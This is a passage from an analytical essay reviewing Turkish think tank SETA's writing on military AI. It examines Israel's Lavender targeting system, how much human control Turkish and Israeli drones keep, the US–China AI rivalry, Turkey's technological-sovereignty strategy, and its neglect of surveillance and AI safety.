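The fixed allowance for civilian deaths is their strongest evidence. Proportionality depends on what a particular attack would achieve, so an army can't apply it by accepting the same number of deaths for every junior fighter. The case on distinction is a little harder to make from the error rate alone, because the report doesn't give an error rate for human analysts, who also make mistakes. The decision to stop examining the evidence for each target is more damaging.

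Their third argument is about accountability. They ask whether the engineers, the commanders or the government would be guilty of a war crime if software made the decision. They think international law has no clear answer.

But the facts Düz and Koçakoğlu present make responsibility easier to assign. Somebody in the Israeli army decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and somebody decided to stop requiring checks. Existing law can deal with people who give such orders. The gap in accountability would be much wider for a weapon that selected and attacked a target with nobody involved. By blaming the algorithms for so much, they weaken their own case against the commanders.

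The report recommends that the United Nations and other international bodies create new treaties and protocols on AI weapons, and that developers keep the technology within ethical and legal limits. It mentions the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but doesn't endorse a ban itself, although SETA's summary describes it as calling for one.

### Comparing Israeli and Turkish systems

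Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by what a person still controls. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human "on the loop", it can select and attack targets by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it needs no human input after activation. Düz and Koçakoğlu apply the term "in the loop" to the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and destroys its target by crashing into it).

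| System | Type | Human role in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | Armed drone | In the loop, with operators at a ground control station |
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | Jet-powered combat drone | Unclear, since voice control affects how a person gives orders and not which decisions are left to the machine |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Loitering munition | Disputed between UN experts and the manufacturer |
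| Harop (Israel) | Loitering munition | In the loop in its usual mode |
| Lavender (Israel) | Software that suggests targets | In the loop formally, but with reported approvals in about 20 seconds |

The Kargu-2, a small rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM, is the most awkward case for SETA. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces of the Tripoli government, Turkey's ally, had used it against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. In the passage that Düz quotes, the experts wrote that it worked "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. If they were right, no human controlled the drone after launch.

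Düz writes that the UN report "speculated" about the attack and that it may point to the first human casualty of an autonomous robot. She adds that STM denied the Kargu-2 could launch fully autonomous attacks. She was right to be cautious, because the words she quotes describe what the weapon could do and don't establish that it killed anyone on its own. But she doesn't examine STM's denial or ask what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator.

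SETA writes more favorably about Turkish military technology than about Israel's. In 2020 Düz wrote that the Kargu and two similar Turkish drones offered many advantages, especially in cities. Five years later, she and Koçakoğlu wrote that autonomous weapons such as the Harop lead to disregard for civilian casualties. They describe Israeli cameras and databases as turning Palestinian areas into a "digital prison", while TechPulse treats a Turkish system that can spot individuals from the air as a technical achievement. *Deadly Algorithms* names the United States, China and Russia as heavy investors in military AI but does not discuss any Turkish weapons.

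In *The Iran case and evolution of AI in battlefield operations*, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues that states can keep talking about human oversight while they automate more and more, until the human merely lends legitimacy to the machine's choice. She is writing about American and Israeli targeting and doesn't apply the point to Turkey. Her reasoning suggests a stricter test, under which an assurance from a government or manufacturer shouldn't be enough to establish that humans are in control.

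SETA's authors could fairly reply that the cases differ in substance, and that they needn't criticize both sides equally when one behaves worse. Six insiders described a program that marked tens of thousands of people and a policy that tolerated 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking fighter. These studies contain no comparable testimony about a Turkish system. The TB2 has human operators, and its guided munitions weigh 14 and 22.5 kilograms, according to Taşdan, so a strike on a vehicle should endanger fewer bystanders than a large unguided bomb on a house. Under the laws of war, legality also depends on how an army uses a weapon, and two armies can use similar weapons very differently.

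That is a good defense of reaching different conclusions, but it doesn't justify using different standards of evidence. A small guided bomb can still hit the wrong person, and the absence of testimony from Turkish insiders may reflect how hard it is to obtain. For Israel, Düz and Koçakoğlu compared official claims with investigative journalism and reports by human rights groups. For Turkey, Düz accepted a state broadcaster's assurance that precision strikes spare civilians. A SETA study of Turkish strikes that used the same methods as the report on Israel might well find a much better record, and it would be far more convincing than the broadcaster's assurance.

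### Effects on Turkish policy

SETA's drone studies came too late to have caused the policy they describe. By Düz's own account, the TB2 entered service in 2014 and carried out its first strike on the PKK in September 2016. Turkey agreed to sell it to Qatar in 2018 and to Ukraine in 2019. Her first study came out in July 2020, when the program was already a success.

Some of her advice is specific enough to test. She wanted a more integrated command of drones across the services, and later urged Turkey to adapt its military strategy to autonomous and AI-driven weapons. Shkurti Özdemir and colleagues describe a similar project called "Digital Unity", which the Turkish defense company HAVELSAN designed to link unmanned aircraft, land vehicles and ships through one command system. But they don't credit SETA with the idea, and they compare the project to an American program that connects forces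 in much the same way, so a foreign model could again explain the resemblance.

*Deadly Algorithms* is even harder to test for influence on Turkish policy. Düz and Koçakoğlu note that some states want a ban on autonomous weapons or tighter controls, while others resist restrictions because of the military advantages, but they don't say which group Turkey belongs to. They address their proposals to the UN and the international community and ask nothing specific of the Turkish government, so a change in Turkey's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons would be hard to trace to their report.

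## SETA's work on the US–China AI rivalry and Turkey's place in it

SETA's writing on the rivalry between the United States and China began with military AI and gradually turned to what Turkey should do. Shkurti Özdemir wrote the first piece, *Artificial Intelligence Application in the Military*, before Turkey had an AI strategy. It covers American and Chinese official documents, the government offices that work on AI in each country, and some military uses, and ends with advice for states like Turkey.

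SETA later published Shkurti Özdemir's doctoral thesis as a book, *Artificial Intelligence ‘Arms Dynamics’* (2024). In it, she concluded that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race, at least not yet.

### Arms race or arms competition

She took the idea of "arms dynamics" from Barry Buzan, an international relations scholar who developed it during the Cold War. Buzan thought it was a mistake to treat every military buildup as abnormal. Technology keeps changing and no authority stands above states, so a government that never updated its weapons would soon be unable to defend itself.

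"Arms dynamics" covers the whole range of this behavior. At the low end, states modernize just enough to maintain the military status quo. In an "arms competition", they also adjust their weapons in response to each other's. An "arms race" is a rivalry so intense that it could lead to war.

Buzan used three models to explain why states arm, and he thought they worked best together:

- **Action–reaction:** a state arms because it sees another state as a threat.
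- **Domestic structure:** the pressure comes from inside the country, where research bodies, arms makers and politicians keep military development going.
- **Technological imperative:** technology advances constantly and much civilian technology has military uses, so every state has to keep up. This is the setting in which the other two models operate.

Shkurti Özdemir added private companies to the domestic model because they play a large role in developing AI. She compared the two countries' data, computing hardware, skilled workers, research, patents, investment and military programs.

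She found that both governments see AI as central to future warfare. The United States wants to keep its existing military lead, while China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. But she thinks neither wants to start a direct war, at least in the short term, so she calls the rivalry an arms competition. She thinks outside threats and domestic motives both matter, but the technological imperative matters most.

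This is a reasonable reading, but it depends on a judgment about intentions that one crisis over Taiwan could overturn. The Cold War superpowers never fought each other directly either, yet they had the best-known arms race. Shkurti Özdemir also isn't quite consistent, since she writes in her introduction that uncertainty about a rival's progress "inexorably propels nations into the kind of arms race" that the United States and China exemplify. The technological imperative is hard to test too, because almost any increase in military AI spending would fit it.

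The review of *Artificial Intelligence “Arms Dynamics”* in *Insight Turkey*, SETA's own journal, calls the book groundbreaking, but this praise counts for little because Shkurti Özdemir is an assistant editor at the journal. The review is more useful for its criticism that the book should say more about the limits of Cold War models and about the ethics, law and governance of military AI.

### The technopolar order

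SETA's authors came to describe the wider setting as a "technopolar order", a world in which a state's influence depends more on its technological capability than on its territory or armies. The term's main promoter at SETA is Erman Akıllı, a professor of international relations and co-author of TechPulse. He and Shkurti Özdemir cite a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article by the American political scientist Ian Bremmer as an earlier source for the term.

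Fatih Sinan Esen's *From Adopter to Innovator* describes the technopolar order as one in which technology companies act as geopolitical powers in their own right. Other SETA authors also discuss companies but focus mainly on states. Their view is more encouraging for Turkey, because a national technology program could raise the country's rank if power lies with states, but would have limited effect if it lies with a few foreign companies.

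*Türkiye's Technological Transformation* (Akıllı and Ataman, 2026) collects 13 chapters on this theme. In their introduction, Akıllı and Ataman warn of "digital asymmetry", the unequal distribution of technology, data and algorithms, which leaves dependent states open to pressure. Since 2025, Muhittin Ataman has sat on the presidential advisory body for security and foreign policy that Duran joined in 2018. Industry minister Kacır wrote the first chapter and the president of TÜBİTAK wrote the second, so the book is partly the state's own account of its policy.

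Akıllı and Shkurti Özdemir's chapter, *Reinforcing Strategic Autonomy through Technological Power*, gives the fullest statement of the theory. They begin with the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey under a deal with Moscow without consulting Ankara. Western arms embargoes followed Turkey's 1974 military operation in Cyprus. They conclude that a state that relies on others for technology can't count on making its own decisions.

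SETA's analysts describe Turkey as seeking Western partners for advanced chips and AI research, working with Chinese companies on 5G and smart cities, and keeping critical systems in Turkish hands. They see this approach as typical of a rising middle power, which has real regional weight but far fewer resources than a great power. They don't recommend isolation, and they think Turkey can help write the international rules for technology.

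The evidence is much weaker than the theory, yet the conclusion calls Turkey "a beacon of hope" for the world. Much of the evidence comes from TechPulse and its small survey, which measures what people think of Turkey's technology, not how autonomous the country is. Akıllı and Shkurti Özdemir also report that Turkey ranked 34th of 83 countries in the Global AI Index for 2024, but they don't mention the government's top-20 target. They cite "one analysis" to support a claim about autonomy, and the endnote refers to a newspaper column by Akıllı.

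In his article, also a chapter in the book, Esen makes a similar claim about rules. He writes that Turkey wants to be a "rule-shaper" and lists its work on AI at the G20, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. The list shows that Turkey takes part, but he doesn't identify a rule that changed as a result. He is more concrete about AI within Turkey, citing, for example, a health ministry system that helps read mammograms and had handled more than 5.5 million screenings by April 2025.

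Shkurti Özdemir applies the theory to diplomacy in SETA's *Türkiye's Technological Diplomacy*. She wants AI to become a tool of foreign policy and Turkey to supply its neighbors with digital services and training as well as drones. Albania is her test case. SETA's later *NATO in the Technopolar World* (2026) extends the idea to alliances and treats deterrence, norms and internal cohesion as parts of a single technological problem for NATO.

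### Two articles on Turkey's AI policy

Two *Daily Sabah* articles from 2026 apply these ideas to specific government documents. Shkurti Özdemir wrote the first, SETA's *Türkiye’s 2026 AI Strategy and the Logic of Middle Power Autonomy*, in January. It examines the Presidential Annual Program, which sets out the government's priorities for the year.

She noticed that AI now appears throughout the program, from customs and tax to health care and farming, whereas earlier programs treated it as an optional upgrade. She calls this "capacity insurance". Middle powers are vulnerable to sanctions, broken supply chains and pressure on public services, and AI could help their governments keep working under strain when they can't keep hiring more officials.

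She argues that this requires Turkey to have enough control over data, models and computing that no outsider can use them as leverage, but that it doesn't need to make everything itself. Great powers have turned the pressure to keep up, which her book calls the technological imperative, into an advantage by letting military and civilian research build on each other. She thinks Turkey could do the same on a smaller scale.

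The insurance argument has a gap, because a tax office that depends on AI running on imported processors is newly exposed to export controls, one of the dangers she wants to insure against.

In June, Yeşiltaş responded to the new AI action plan in SETA's *Türkiye’s AI Strategy and the Coming Technological Order*. He argues in five steps:

1. The United States and China are drawing other countries into their technological systems, and the resulting dependence gives them political leverage.
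2. Turkey can't compete at the frontier of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products rely. Trying to would waste scarce resources.
3. It can still build enough capability of its own in the fields that matter most for its autonomy, deterrence, exports and bargaining power.
4. It has already done so in defense, and it is now working on language models, including TÜBİTAK's Bilge and a "Great Turkic Language Model" planned with the Organization of Turkic States.
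5. Turkey can therefore offer African, Gulf and other governments a "credible third option" besides the American and Chinese systems.

The second step is unusually frank for a SETA author writing about a government program. Yeşiltaş also admits that Turkey plans to invest a fraction of what the leading powers are mobilizing, and that turning the plan into lasting capability will be harder than announcing it.

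### How credible is the "third option"?

The claim is most convincing for drones. Yeşiltaş counts more than three dozen states that have sought Turkish defense systems, and a government that buys a Turkish drone avoids choosing between an American and a Chinese one.

This success hasn't spread to civilian technology, according to *The Trilemma of Turkish Techno-Nationalism* (2025), published by the German foreign policy institute SWP. Çağdaş Üngör, a political scientist at Marmara University, wrote it while a fellow at SWP. The German foreign ministry helps fund SWP's Turkey center, but Üngör writes independently of SETA and the Turkish government.

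She puts high-tech products at 3.6 percent of Turkey's exports. Kacır's chapter gives a more flattering picture, reporting that exports of "medium-high and high-technology" products grew from $10.3 billion in 2002 to $101.2 billion. Both figures can be right, since the broader category includes ordinary cars and machinery. The narrower figure is a better guide to Turkey's prospects in AI.

Üngör argues that Turkey depends on the United States, China and the European Union. Turkey needs American chips for major AI projects, and American platforms dominate its social media. Its largest telecom operators, Turkcell and Türk Telekom, have deals with China's Huawei to build 5G networks. The European Union is its main export market and the model for much of its digital law. Tighter rules for American platforms could anger Washington, and a deeper split between the United States and China might force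 Turkey to choose a side.

Akıllı and Shkurti Özdemir see skillful balancing in many of the same ties. Balancing works when a buyer can switch suppliers. But Üngör wrote in May 2025 that Chinese companies couldn't yet replace Nvidia for the most advanced chips, so Washington could limit Turkey's AI projects whatever Ankara's relations with Beijing. *Türkiye as a Middle Power in AI Governance*, published by TASAM, another Turkish think tank, also identifies access to advanced processors as a weakness.

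Six months before Yeşiltaş's article, Akıllı had already written in SETA's *Mapping 2025’s Strategic Technology Race for Türkiye* that states without a secure chip supply have only "contingent power". He thinks Turkey is gradually reducing this dependence through partnerships and domestic investment, but he gives no figures. Yeşiltaş discusses chip controls as a tool of great-power rivalry, but he doesn't say where the processors for Turkey's planned gigawatt of data centers will come from.

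Cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet, pose a similar problem. TRT World Research Centre's *Türkiye and the Future of AI Sovereignty* describes complete self-sufficiency as impossible. It proposes keeping critical national systems under domestic control and using global cloud platforms for commercial ones. The centre is the research arm of the state broadcaster, so this is not a hostile view.

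Turkey has made more progress on language models. Üngör wrote that TÜBİTAK's Turkish model was far from complete, and a year later Yeşiltaş was able to cite it by name. But he gives no test results or user numbers, and people may not use a national product even if it exists. In 2021, for example, the government promoted Turkcell's messaging app BiP as an alternative to WhatsApp, with little success.

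Yeşiltaş doesn't put numbers on the investment gap. The target in Turkey's action plan is at least $10 billion. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. A month later the Chinese company Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, more than five times Turkey's minimum national target. All of these figures are announcements rather than money spent.

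The Turkic language model is the most original part of the "third option", and it doesn't require Turkey to match those sums. Turkey has advantages, including related languages and an existing organization of states. The model's success will depend on whether ministries and companies in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan use it when American and Chinese models are available.

They may also have political doubts. Yeşiltaş hopes the project will shape the "cognitive infrastructure" of a region stretching from the Balkans to Central Asia. By his own reasoning, supplying other states with technology makes them dependent and then gives the supplier leverage over them. He doesn't explain why a Kazakh official should worry less about this when the supplier is Turkey.

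For now, a country that chose Turkish AI to avoid depending on the United States or China would probably get a product running on American chips, so the United States would keep much of its leverage. The product could still be worth having, because a local-language model with more favorable contract terms may suit a small state better than an American or Chinese one.

### Surveillance, rights and AI safety

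SETA's authors write about sovereignty mainly as protecting the state from foreigners and say much less about protecting citizens from the state. Yeşiltaş argues that a state without its own language models can't "govern its own informational environment", but he doesn't say what a government should be allowed to do with that control.

Üngör thinks Turkish practice often makes technological sovereignty hard to distinguish from censorship. The law requires large platforms to keep offices in Turkey, which makes it easier for the government to demand that they remove posts or restrict accounts. After the authorities jailed Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, they used surveillance cameras to identify protesters. She expects Turkey to learn from China as it adds AI and facial recognition to its security services.

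None of this appears in the two *Daily Sabah* articles or in the chapter by Akıllı and Shkurti Özdemir. In the chapter, they do describe how people under digital influence take part in their own "subjection" by giving away personal data. They then assert, without evidence, that Turkey's approach is different because it emphasizes connection over domination. Akıllı's review of technology in 2025 also omits Turkey's restrictions that year on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, over alleged insults to Erdoğan and others.

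Shkurti Özdemir's January article comes closest to the subject. She welcomes the government's plans for risk assessments, certification and ethical rules for AI in public services, and warns that AI could make official decisions opaque and weaken trust. But she doesn't ask who would check the government, or how a citizen could challenge a decision by an automated tax or welfare system. Esen notes that much of the former Digital Transformation Office's work has passed to the state's cybersecurity agency. This makes outside checks more important.

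Yeşiltaş is far more relaxed about weapons than *Deadly Algorithms* is. He describes munitions that choose and attack targets without a human as a normal part of modern war. He also praises the Kargu for using machine learning to classify and engage targets, but doesn't say whether a person has to approve the attack.

The safety of the most advanced models gets even less attention. TechPulse proposed an AI Safety Institute, but neither of the 2026 articles discusses how to test powerful models, prevent their misuse or keep them under human control. This is a serious omission because if Turkey can't build frontier models, as Yeşiltaş concedes, its safety will depend partly on models that other countries build, and a Turkish language model won't protect it from their failures.
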